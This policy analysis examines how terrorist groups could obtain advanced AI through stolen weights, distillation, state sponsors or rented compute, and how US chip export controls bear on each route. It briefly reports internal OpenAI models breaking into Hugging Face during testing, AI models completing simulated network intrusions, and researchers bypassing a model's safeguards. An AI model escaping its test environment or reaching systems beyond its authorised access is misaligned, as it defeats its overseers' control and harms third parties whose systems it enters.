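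The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) says Anthropic told reporters it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. The company found no evidence that its own systems were affected, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Although headlines called this a leak, the users seem only to have been able to send the model requests. Anthropic could stop those requests, but temporary access might still be enough for a terrorist with a short list of questions, who would need a contact with the right login rather than ten professional hackers.

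In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in a company conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors charged him under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

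A hidden microphone could pick up ideas about how to train a better model, though it would be of little use for stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such ideas are much harder to protect than weights because a brief conversation can give them away. A rival company or a state could use them, but a terrorist group would still need the money and chips for a training run.

States may already have stolen weights without anyone else knowing. RAND says most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A theft by a criminal gang would be harder to hide, because the gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen weights than that states have not.

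### Whether AI makes theft easier

RAND's classes of attackers assume that people do most of the work of an attack, but AI could let a small team do the work of a larger one. After AI models became much better at hacking in April 2026, the most reliable closed models could complete a simulated attack on a company network in more than half of attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

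Those 20 hours are a small part of the effort RAND describes, since ten people working full time for three months would put in nearly 5,000 hours. The simulated network was also much easier to attack than a well-run laboratory should be. It had no defenders, so the models never had to move terabytes of data past a security team.

OpenAI models also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July while undergoing internal tests (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). This is stronger evidence than a simulation, though Hugging Face exists to share models with the public. A gang would have to bypass the developer's safeguards on a similar model or use an open one such as Kimi K3, which was much less reliable in the simulation.

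Defenders use AI too. OpenAI said its models helped it work out where the hidden recorder came from. For now, AI probably helps thieves more against a careless contractor than against the systems that hold a frontier model's weights.

### Buying, leaking and theft by a state

A terrorist group might try to buy a stolen model. Criminals already sell leaked data, malicious software and access to companies' networks, and hackers working for states use these markets too, according to INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank. But a gang that had stolen frontier weights could charge a state or a rival company far more than a terrorist cell could pay. Selling to terrorists would also give intelligence agencies more reason to look for the gang.

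The price would probably fall as the weights spread, because each buyer could copy and resell them. A terrorist group is therefore more likely to buy late than early, and by then an open model might be just as good. The gang might instead prefer to keep the weights and sell access to the model, as it could with any model it ran on its own machines.

An insider with a political or personal grievance could do more damage by publishing the weights for free than by selling them, because terrorists could get them as quickly as anyone else without having to find a seller. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Reducing access would make an insider leak less likely, but it could slow the developer's research.

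States have the best chance of stealing a closed model, and defences against their most determined operations are still at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for stopping such operations, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls stopping them one of the hardest problems in AI security.

A state that stole a model would normally want to keep it secret, but the weights could still leak, as a US National Security Agency hacking tool did before the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. The tool helped WannaCry infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack, but by then the tool was public and criminals could use it too. Fewer groups could use leaked weights, because a large model needs expensive hardware, whereas WannaCry ran on ordinary computers.

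### Copying a model through its answers

A group can imitate a closed model without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's answers. The new model learns some of the closed model's abilities, mainly on the kinds of task those answers covered. RAND treats distillation separately from model extraction, which is an attempt to recover the original model. Its experts were very uncertain about how feasible extraction was.

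In 2024 RAND estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so 100 million tokens of answers would have cost less than $500. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would add about $80 in rented computing. Today's closed models may cost more to use, but a group with a small budget could still afford the basic costs of teaching a model a narrow skill.

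Copying a frontier model's abilities across many subjects would take far more questions, and engineers to choose them and test the results. An AI company already has those engineers and a model to improve. It can use answers from a competitor's model to save on research, then sell the improved model to its customers.

An armed group has less to gain from copying a model than a company does, because it usually wants help with particular problems and can act on useful answers without training anything. Refusals also limit what the group can copy, because a refused question doesn't produce a useful training example. A group that could reliably get past the refusals would need a copy mainly if it wanted to work offline or feared losing its account. RAND's SL3 measures include limiting how many requests one account can make, which would hinder both companies and armed groups, though a company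 could probably open more accounts.

In July 2026 senior American officials accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, and two of the officials called it "stealing". Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on companies that distil American models, but this uncertainty makes it hard to predict how much sanctions would slow those companies down.

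Distillation is most useful to terrorists when a company distills a closed model and publishes the new model's weights. Terrorists can then download a model whose abilities came partly from the closed one, without querying the closed model or training anything themselves. If Moonshot's own research accounts for most of Kimi K3's ability, stopping distillation would do little to limit the abilities terrorists can get this way.

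### What developers could disclose

Developers could disclose much more about how exposed their weights are without helping thieves. They could publish rough ranges for the number of employees, contractors and partners who can copy the full weights, and for the number of separate places where copies exist. They could also tell a government tester, in confidence, how long it would take to transfer the full weights out of their systems. A company where 20 people are authorised to copy the weights and the transfer would take two months is much less exposed than one where 500 people are authorised and it would take an afternoon.

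Outside testers could then try to steal a harmless file as large as the real weights. One team would have $10,000 and a few weeks, another would have $1 million and several months, and a third would start with a senior researcher's access. RAND already recommends outside tests of insider threats at SL3, and attempts to take weights at SL4. The developer would fix any weaknesses and then publish how far each team got and how soon the developer's staff noticed. If the team with $10,000 got the file, the developer could hardly claim to be safe from criminal gangs. Testers should repeat the exercise with each major advance in AI hacking, since earlier results may no longer hold.

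Developers should also report incidents of stolen weights, leaked weights and unauthorised use separately, and publish the totals even when they are zero. When a company says it has found no sign of theft, it should explain whether its records would have shown a theft.

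## Whether states would pass AI to armed groups they sponsor

An armed group that can't steal a closed model might get one, or access to one, from a government that supports it. States have given such groups money, missiles and training for decades, but have usually withheld their most dangerous weapons. There is good public evidence that sponsors supply weapons and targeting intelligence, but very little that they supply AI.

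### What a sponsor could hand over

| What the sponsor provides | How it could limit or withdraw it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and training | Stop paying for accounts; the skills remain | Payment records, the AI company's logs, captured trainers |
| Model files | Hardly at all once the group has a copy | An unpublished model on a seized computer |
| Chips | Withhold spare parts and replacements | Serial numbers, shipping records |
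| Answers from a model on its own machines | Refuse a request, or cut off access at once | Intercepted messages, login records |
| A finished weapon with AI inside | Ration the weapons, or restrict their software | Wreckage, weapons seized on the way |

When a state sponsor pays for an armed group's chatbot accounts, the AI company still controls the service, and it may be in a country hostile to the sponsor. The Islamic State's visitors to Nigeria supplied accounts and training without a government behind them. A government could also provide genuine passports and front companies with real bank accounts, which would make the chatbot accounts harder to detect.

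A sponsor has the most control if it runs the model for the group. It sees every question the group asks, so it learns what the group is planning and can refuse to help. But if investigators obtained records of those questions, the sponsor could hardly claim that it knew nothing about an attack.

A finished weapon falls in between. The sponsor decides how many to send and could, for example, train a drone's software to recognise only warships. That limit would restrain a group with no programmers, but one with good engineers might replace the software.

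### Why sponsors hold back

Daniel Byman, co-author of the sceptical CSIS brief, has long studied Iran's support for armed groups. In *Iran, Terrorism, and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2008), he argued that Iran was unlikely to give such groups chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to the text Brookings published, Iran had by then backed dozens of violent groups and had possessed chemical weapons for more than 15 years, but had never passed any on.

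The National Interest's *Why States are Turning to Proxy War* says that many sponsors set limits because they fear retaliation or damage to their reputations. Iran kept chemical weapons even from Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement to which it is exceptionally close.

A sponsor might hope to escape punishment by staying anonymous. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks a sponsor could not count on this after a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. American laboratories cannot always trace nuclear material, but the country's main strength in identifying culprits is the routine intelligence work that already foils other plots. Few groups have more than one or two sponsors, so identifying the group usually leaves investigators with few suspects.

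Sponsors also worry about losing control. Hamas took money and weapons from Iran, but cut ties with it for several years over the Syrian war. A group can also grow strong enough to threaten its sponsor's interests, or drag the sponsor into a war it doesn't want.

None of this makes restraint permanent. After the United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran did not respond with terrorism. In *Why Didn't Iran Use Terrorism?*, Byman suggests that it may have lacked the means, feared escalation or been waiting for a better moment. It may also have thought terrorism unnecessary because its missiles, drones and attacks on shipping were already imposing costs. He concludes that Iran's restraint is "contingent rather than permanent". Iran may also have been less restrained than it seemed. According to CSIS, the United States arrested a senior member of Kataib Hezbollah,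 an Iraqi group close to Iran, and accused him of planning attacks on Jewish sites in America.

### Whether these reasons apply to AI

CSIS expects the same caution to apply to AI. It thinks sponsors will mostly use AI to give their proxies targeted support, such as help with propaganda, influence campaigns and disruptive hacking. One reason it gives is that a group with an advanced system might develop abilities that its sponsor did not foresee or want.

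A state would fear exposure less when passing on a model file than when passing on a warhead. A file has no factory markings, and if it is a copy of a published model, anyone could have supplied it. A state's own unpublished model would be much more incriminating, although the state could claim that somebody had stolen it. But the Belfer Center's argument doesn't depend on tracing the weapon. Intelligence agencies could still learn about the state's relationship with the group from intercepted calls, informers and captured trainers. They would find it harder to prove that AI had made the attack possible, so a sponsor might expect to be punished for the attack but not for supplying the AI.

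The fear of losing control is stronger with AI than with conventional weapons. A group that receives 100 missiles has fewer after each attack, but it could use a model indefinitely and pass copies to its allies. The sponsor's domestic enemies might eventually get a copy too. Still, sponsors have accepted this kind of risk before. Iran has helped the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, to make their own weapons, and it can't take that knowledge back.

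Much depends on whether a sponsor sees AI as more like a missile or a chemical weapon. Iran has given its allies ballistic missiles, so it does not seem to withhold weapons just because they are advanced. I expect a sponsor to treat software that helps a drone find a ship like any other guidance equipment, and share it when useful. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is closer to the weapons that Iran has withheld, especially since an outbreak might reach the sponsor's own population.

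A sponsor also needs AI that the armed group couldn't get on its own. Iran is not known to have trained a frontier model, so for now it could mostly pass on models that its allies could download themselves. The United States and China have much stronger closed models, but they would also have more to lose from sharing one, since it might leak to a rival.

### Iran's record with drones and missiles

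The best evidence about what Iran shares comes from intercepted shipments. According to a US military statement quoted by Crisis Group, American forces stopped a boat in January 2024 that was carrying propulsion systems, guidance equipment and warheads from Iran for Houthi missiles. In June 2025 Yemen's government seized 750 tons of weapons and other illicit equipment. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) treats the seizure as proof that violations of the arms embargo continue.

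The forces that make these seizures are usually fighting the Houthis, so independent examination matters. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, has documented more than 800 missile and drone parts from seizures in 2024 and 2025. Its *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* finds evidence of continuing supply from Iran. The Jerusalem Post reports that parts from the June 2025 seizure were linked to at least a dozen weapon systems, ten of them missiles. Some electronic components were less than two years old, which suggests that the suppliers were sending new systems and not just old stock.

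Different groups' weapons also contain similar parts. *Debris of Intercepted UAVs*, from the Alma Center, an Israeli research organisation, describes one type of engine found in both Houthi and Hezbollah drones. According to the paper, two of the drones, one used by each group, are probably variants of the same design.

The Houthis have come to need less direct help. According to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, they assemble weapons in Yemen from parts that arrive from many places by roundabout routes, sometimes on the boats of traders who don't know what they are carrying. UN experts reported in November 2026 that the group had expanded its arms industry considerably since 2018 and 2019. i24NEWS's *كيف يصنع الحوثيون أسلحتهم؟*, an Arabic account of their findings, lists motors, batteries, sensors, processors and flight controllers that are also sold to civilians.

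The Century Foundation's *From Spoke to Hub* counts the Houthis among the very few groups in Iran's network that have gone from receiving help to cultivating new partners of their own. A sponsor that gave the Houthis an AI model would therefore have to consider whom they might give it to. The Houthis have also become much harder to coerce. In September 2026 a rapid advance gave them control of the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen’s Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026).

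Later that autumn, the UN Security Council moved to cut off the civilian parts and chemicals the Houthis use to make weapons. Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile* reports that the Council plans to decide by 11 January 2027 what states must do about a list of specific items. Customs officers can check shipments for items such as motors or flight controllers if they are listed, but a state can send a model file electronically, without it passing through a port.

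### Targeting help from satellites

Satellite intelligence is the closest precedent for a state that keeps an AI system to itself and shares only the outputs with an armed group it sponsors. During the Houthis' attacks on Red Sea shipping, a senior officer of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps sat on the group's military council and passed it intelligence from satellites and spy ships. Iran could have stopped supplying this intelligence at any time. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese and Russian Satellite Feeds Aid Iranian War Effort* (2026), which describes the arrangement, says the Houthis added reports from fishing boats and coastal radar.

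Some of the images allegedly came from China. In April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company, of "directly supporting" Houthi attacks on American interests. The Financial Times had just reported, citing American officials, that the company was supplying images for targeting warships and other vessels (both claims are in Malay Mail, 2025). The department's spokeswoman at first gave no details of the support, then referred to satellite imagery (Al Arabiya, *US says China satellite company aiding attacks by Yemen's Houthis*, 2025).

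The State Department published little evidence for this accusation. It described the support as direct, whereas The Maritime Executive says Iran passed the Chinese images on. The accusation also does not establish that the Chinese government ordered the company to help, although the spokeswoman said Beijing had kept supporting the company after American officials raised the matter privately.

Machine learning can make satellite images more useful. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned Chang Guang and two other Chinese firms for helping Iran during that year's war. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that one of them, MizarVision, bought commercial images and used machine learning to label aircraft, fuel stores and radar at American bases. American defence intelligence officials reportedly judged that Iran was using the results to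 plan strikes.

The MizarVision case is a fairly good example of AI-assisted targeting by a foreign company, but the alleged user was a state. MizarVision also posted its images on public websites, where the Houthis could have seen them without help. The US State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* calls them "open-source images". A government could help an armed group by publishing images in the same way, and it would have no transfer to hide.

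News reports disagree about why the United States had previously sanctioned Chang Guang. JNS's *Trump admin sanctions three Chinese firms providing satellite imagery of US assets* says it was for supplying the Houthis, while IBTimes UK says it was for helping Russia and that the accusation about the Houthis came later.

### AI inside the weapons

A drone can fly itself with little or no AI. SpaceWar cites experts who say that Houthi drones use satellite navigation and "fly autonomously along pre-programmed waypoints". The flight controllers in the UN experts' latest findings similarly keep an aircraft stable and on course, but a drone needs other software to recognise a target.

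Better evidence of AI comes from Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a modernised Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, that Russia had launched. Ukraine's military intelligence agency found that it carried an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for AI and video. The agency said the equipment compared camera images with stored models so that the drone could correct its aim or choose a target. UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed 136* reports that the agency judged the drone to be Iranian-made, and that some changes might indicate joint work with Russia.

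Iran has also supplied Shaheds to the Houthis, according to an analyst quoted by SpaceWar, so supplying the newer version would be a small change. But the drone that Ukraine examined had gone to a state. Similar equipment may have reached the Houthis or Hezbollah without being publicly reported, but the seized parts described above don't establish that it has.

Finding a chip in a weapon does not prove what the weapon uses it for, either. In August 2026 Ukraine announced that it had found the same type of Nvidia computer in a new Russian missile. Slashdot's *Ukraine Finds Nvidia AI Chip In New Russian Missile* quotes a report that this "potentially" indicated AI. The evidence on another Russian drone, the V2U, is stronger because several clues agree. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* reports that the drone had only one satellite-navigation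 module and appeared to navigate by matching live video to stored pictures of the ground.

### What a group would still need a sponsor for

An armed group hardly needs a sponsor to get a chatbot. Boko Haram got one without a sponsor's help, and anyone can download an open model. The Houthis, who are richer than most armed groups, tax people and control the telecommunications sector in their territory, so they could probably buy a few good computers without Iran's help.

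I think state help would add most to AI-guided weapons such as drones. A small vision model fits on a cheap computer, but it has to be trained on images like those the drone's camera will capture. A state may have thousands of infrared images of warships, in different weather and from different angles, while an armed group may have only what it can find online. Someone also has to connect the model's output to the flight controls and test the drone repeatedly. Iran has engineers, test ranges and wreckage from its own attacks to learn from. A state's help could therefore include AI even if it never sent a chatbot or a data-centre chip.

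A sponsor's live intelligence would also be hard to replace with AI. Even a good model cannot locate a ship for the Houthis without recent images or radar data. If the sponsor supplies those, it may as well run the AI itself and send only the coordinates, which would reveal less about its methods.

The sceptical view is therefore right about general advice but only partly right about weapons. It would also be wrong if a state had a closed model with a dangerous ability that no open model yet matched, and valued an advantage of a few months enough to risk losing control of the model.

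### What would settle it

Intact weapons seized at sea would be better evidence than wreckage, because an explosion may destroy the memory chips. Investigators would copy any software they found and check whether it contained a trained model. They could then run the model on test images to see what it recognised, and check whether the weapon's controls acted on the result. This would distinguish a drone that chooses targets from one that only has a computer capable of doing so.

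To show that a state supplied the model in an armed group's weapon, investigators should compare it with published models and with the software in the state's own weapons. Finding the same unpublished model in an Iranian drone and a Houthi drone would be strong evidence of a transfer. A published model or a commercial computer would be much weaker evidence, because the Houthis could have downloaded the model or bought the computer through a dealer.

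Seized computers could reveal the other forms of help. Login records might show that the group used a server run by the sponsor, and receipts might show who paid for a commercial account. Engineers who had left the group could say who trained the model and where the pictures came from. Their testimony would be especially useful if the group had used a service run abroad, because that might leave only a set of coordinates in the weapon.

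The UN experts on Yemen are well placed to do some of this work, and the Security Council has extended their mandate until December 2027. But the panel had no arms expert while preparing its 2025 report, so the report contained no detailed analysis of weapons. Its lack of findings about AI is therefore poor evidence that the Houthis had no AI. Future panels should include both an arms expert and someone who can examine software.

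## Whether chip controls touch any of these routes

American controls on AI chips do very little to stop a terrorist group from getting AI by any of the routes described so far. Most of the controls govern sales to particular countries and to companies based there. A rule from November 2026 also governs rented computing, but only above the equivalent of 758 Nvidia H100 chips. That is more than thirty times what a group would need to run the largest open model. The controls might help indirectly by slowing the Chinese developers whose models terrorists can download.

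### What the controls cover now

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, lists 24 such countries. They include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Iraq, Lebanon, Somalia and Yemen, where armed groups are strong.

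The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses these licences. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made a partial exception for China and Macau. BIS now decides case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200.

A company from a listed country can't avoid the rules by opening a subsidiary elsewhere, because the subsidiary needs a licence too. BIS confirmed this in May, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

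In November BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up with prohibited users. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved parties.

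These rules on shipments have no minimum quantity, so they would apply to an armed group in Somalia that openly ordered a single H100. This is the most direct effect that chip controls have on terrorists, but the group could easily avoid it by renting a chip or having a supporter buy one in a country that isn't listed. Nigeria, for example, isn't listed, so a buyer there does not need a licence merely because of where he lives.

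### The November rule

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could often rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

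Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from the listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The figure is the sum for all the chips involved, at one site or at several sites that share their work. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts it into hardware:

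12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 ≈ 758 H100s

With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips are enough.

To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, an exporter has to ask the data centre how it checks its customers and whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. The rule also applies when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a company from a listed country, or supplies models to it.

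If a data centre starts renting large amounts of computing to a Chinese company after its chips arrive, its operator then needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will consider applications case by case.

No general licence exceptions apply, but the rule excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services and content. The exclusion doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software. Katten notes that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to conflict with the rule's text, because the introduction says operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

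The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that a Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Virginia, but predicts that BIS will deal with this.

BIS also says that an older rule from 2023 has always covered a data centre if a company from a listed country uses more than half of its computing. As the law firms describe it, this test has no 12-million minimum, so it might apply if a front company based in Yemen rented most of a very small data centre. Renting 24 chips in a large data centre would not meet the test, and a group could also avoid it by registering the front company in a country that isn't listed.

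### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may not have the legal power to impose all of the rule, because it previously advised that supplying computing capacity is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill on rented chips that BIS had supported, passed the House in January but had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale thinks BIS's authority for parts of the rule is unclear without the Act.

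In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation says the US Commerce Department considered regulating rented computing in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers decided it lacked the authority. A data centre company that lost a large Chinese customer would have good reason to make the same argument in court.

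*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill. If the Remote Access Security Act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Whether it passes would make little difference to terrorism, since the Senate's version is limited to four countries.

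### What each route needs

A group that fine-tunes a large open model might rent eight H100s for less than four hours. Eight H100s are about 1 percent of the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. The largest open model needs at least 18 H100s just to hold its weights and 24 to run comfortably, which is about 3 percent of the threshold. A single customer could run 31 copies of that model at once and still be below the threshold.

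| Route | Chips the group needs | Does the November rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial account | None of its own | No |
| Jailbreak | None of its own | No |
| Open-weight download | From one gaming card to 24 H100s | No |
| Rented compute | 8 H100s to fine-tune, 24 to run the largest model | No, unless the group rents about thirty times as much and counts as a company from a listed country |
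| Stolen weights | A couple of dozen data-centre chips | No |
| Transfer from a state | Whatever the state uses | Only to large rentals by the state's companies |

Even a very ambitious group could stay below the threshold. With 757 H100s, it could train the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier in a little over three days. Renting that many chips for a month would cost about $1.5 million, which is more than almost any cell could afford, though Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded it easily.

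Aum also shows why lowering the threshold would not be enough. It could have afforded about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the number in the rule. But Aum was Japanese, and Japan isn't on the list, so it could have rented all of them without anyone needing a licence. (The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, had its own exemption for small customers. By coincidence, the exemption was also about 1,700 chips a year.)

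Chip controls come closest to blocking a route when a state supplies the AI. Iran's companies can't legally buy advanced American chips or rent them in large numbers, which makes it harder for Iran to train a frontier model that it could pass to an armed group. But Iran can download an open model and run it for its allies on a few dozen smuggled chips. Weapons also don't depend on data-centre chips. The Shahed drone that Ukraine examined contained a small Nvidia computer, despite separate and much broader American restrictions on trade with Iran and Russia.

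The most useful side effect of chip controls for counterterrorism might be the customer records they produce. Foreign data centres will have to learn more about who owns their customers to answer exporters' questions, and some may start asking every customer for proof of identity. Police could later use those records. But BIS wants the data centres to look for owners from China and other listed countries, and a lone attacker with a British passport would easily pass this check.

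### Gaming cards

BIS has treated consumer graphics cards much more leniently than data-centre chips. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes exceptions for certain chips that are not for data centres. Exporters could send these chips to China and other embargoed countries after giving BIS 25 days' notice, and to many other countries with no notice.

A top gaming card has enough computing power to fall under the controls. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, has about 5,300 TPP by BIS's formula, a third of an H100's. It would take more than 2,200 of these cards to exceed 12 million TPP, while someone running a 30-billion-parameter model needs one or two.

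TPP is also a poor guide to what someone can do at home, where memory is the main limit. A government that wanted to limit private use of AI would have to regulate memory in ordinary computers, and no one has seriously proposed that.

Export rules do not apply to a graphics card that someone buys in a shop in their own country. Most lone attackers in the United States, Britain or France could buy a suitable computer already in stock at a local shop, so no chip would need to cross a border after the sale.

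### Slowing the developers of open models

The best argument that chip controls help against terrorism is still that they might weaken or delay Chinese developers' next open models by leaving those developers with fewer chips.

Some evidence supports this. Fedasiuk, citing a White House statement, says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. The November rule restricts this kind of remote access.

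ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing, and about a third of what its developers could use to train their most advanced models. It estimates that the rule could delay Chinese companies' access to computing by about six months. A delay that long would require BIS to enforce the rule well enough to stop roughly half of the rented computing, because each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028.

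Even a three-month delay would help defenders. They had 131 days before an open model matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and the delay would have given them about 220.

However, ChinaTalk expects the rule to delay what Chinese models can do by less than it delays China's computing power, because Chinese developers can learn from American discoveries, distil American models or use stolen weights. It also asks whether a shortage of chips would lead to more attempts at theft. If it did, the rule would slow the development of open models but make the weights of closed models less safe.

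Enforcement is also doubtful. One data centre company in Malaysia gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Such a customer could claim that much of its computing is for recommendations. Other Chinese companies may rent through intermediaries. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

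The rule would not affect every developer of open models either. Mistral is French, and American companies also publish weights. A Chinese developer that lacked the chips to serve its own customers might even have more reason to publish its weights, since other companies could then run the model for it.

The controls probably delay the strongest open models, likely by months at most. The delay helps more against hacking than against biological weapons, because defences against biological weapons take longer to build. It is too early to measure what the November rule has added, because data centres still have until February to get their licences.

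### Making a rogue service more expensive

Chip controls might raise costs for a criminal gang that sells access to a model stripped of its safeguards, particularly if the gang works from Russia and has to buy smuggled hardware.

But higher costs would rarely stop the gang, because the costs are low to begin with. Renting 24 H100s continuously costs about $47,000 a month, which 500 subscribers could cover by paying $94 each. If controls doubled the gang's costs, it would need to charge $188 or find another 500 customers. Some beginners might drop out at the higher price, but a terrorist cell with a few thousand dollars would not. A gang that used a smaller model could also charge much less.

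The gang could also avoid the higher price by renting chips in a country where they are legal. Its rental would be far below 12 million TPP, so the data centre's main reasons to refuse it would be fraud, complaints about the gang's activities, or the data centre's own customer rules. A chip shortage raised rental prices by about a third during 2026. There is no sign that this put such services out of business, though nobody has counted them properly.

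### If dangerous tasks come to need more computing

Chip controls would matter more if the most dangerous uses of AI came to require running thousands of copies of a model at once. The case for tracking chips partly depends on this possibility. ChinaTalk notes that the November threshold is low enough to cover large-scale use of models as well as training.

Current evidence suggests that non-state actors need much less computing power than 757 H100s provide. Renting that many for a month costs $1.5 million. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack with an open model costs $46, so the same money would pay for more than 30,000 attempts. Many of the questions that Boko Haram's members described would have taken a model a few seconds to answer.

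In future, a model might find a new way to break into well-defended software only after a very long search, so attackers who could afford more computing would succeed more often. Money would then be the first obstacle for most terrorist groups, and a provider's own checks on large customers the second. The November rule would still apply only to companies from listed countries. To catch a terrorist group that rented 1,000 chips through a company in Kenya or Spain, BIS would have to write a rule that covers what customers do, whatever country they come from.

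### Laws that name terrorists

Other American laws target terrorists directly, with no minimum amount of computing.

Under an executive order from September 2001, the Treasury can put people and organisations on a sanctions list for supporting terrorism. Americans may not do business with them, which includes providing services such as a chatbot or a rented server. The Treasury can fine a company that breaks this rule even if it didn't know who its customer was.

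It is a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a group that the State Department has designated a foreign terrorist organisation. The term covers training, expert advice, equipment and other services. Boko Haram, ISWAP and the Houthis are all designated. Helping with a terrorist crime is a related offence, even if no designated group is involved.

Exporters need a licence to send anything covered by American export rules to a person or group under terrorism sanctions, whether it is an ordinary gaming card or an H100.

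The law already forbids American companies from supplying Boko Haram with even one subscription. But its members got their subscriptions through foreign supporters, and an AI company that checked those supporters' names against the sanctions list might have found no match. Strict penalties give companies a reason to check, but a check works only if a listed person uses his own name, and most lone attackers are not on a list until after they attack.

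Front companies are a similar problem. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that extended some of its restrictions to affiliates of companies and people already on its lists. It then suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it extends the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The offence of material support applies much more readily to the supporter than to the AI company. Someone in France who pays for ISWAP to use a chatbot knows whom he is helping, while the company sees only a customer with a French bank card. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court ruled that social media companies were not liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group had used their services, which were open to everyone. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download would probably make the same argument,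 and it has no list of customers to check.

These laws are still more useful against terrorists than chip controls, because they apply to small amounts of help and let prosecutors go after the people who provide it. Governments could make the laws more effective by helping companies recognise customers who act for someone else, for instance by sharing the names of known intermediaries. Even then, the laws would do nothing about a group that uses a downloaded model without outside help.

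### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In one case, the American government used export law to restrict access to particular models. Its order of 12 June 2026 against access by foreign users led Anthropic to turn off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June.

The argument over the order appears to have centred on hacking, particularly the Amazon researchers' claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the claimed bypass was.

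Even if Amazon's researchers were right, nationality was a poor way to decide who should have access. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, an American planning an attack could have kept his account while a Canadian hospital's security team lost theirs. The order also fitted badly with BIS's older advice that providing computing capacity was not an export, although access to a model and access to a chip are legally different.

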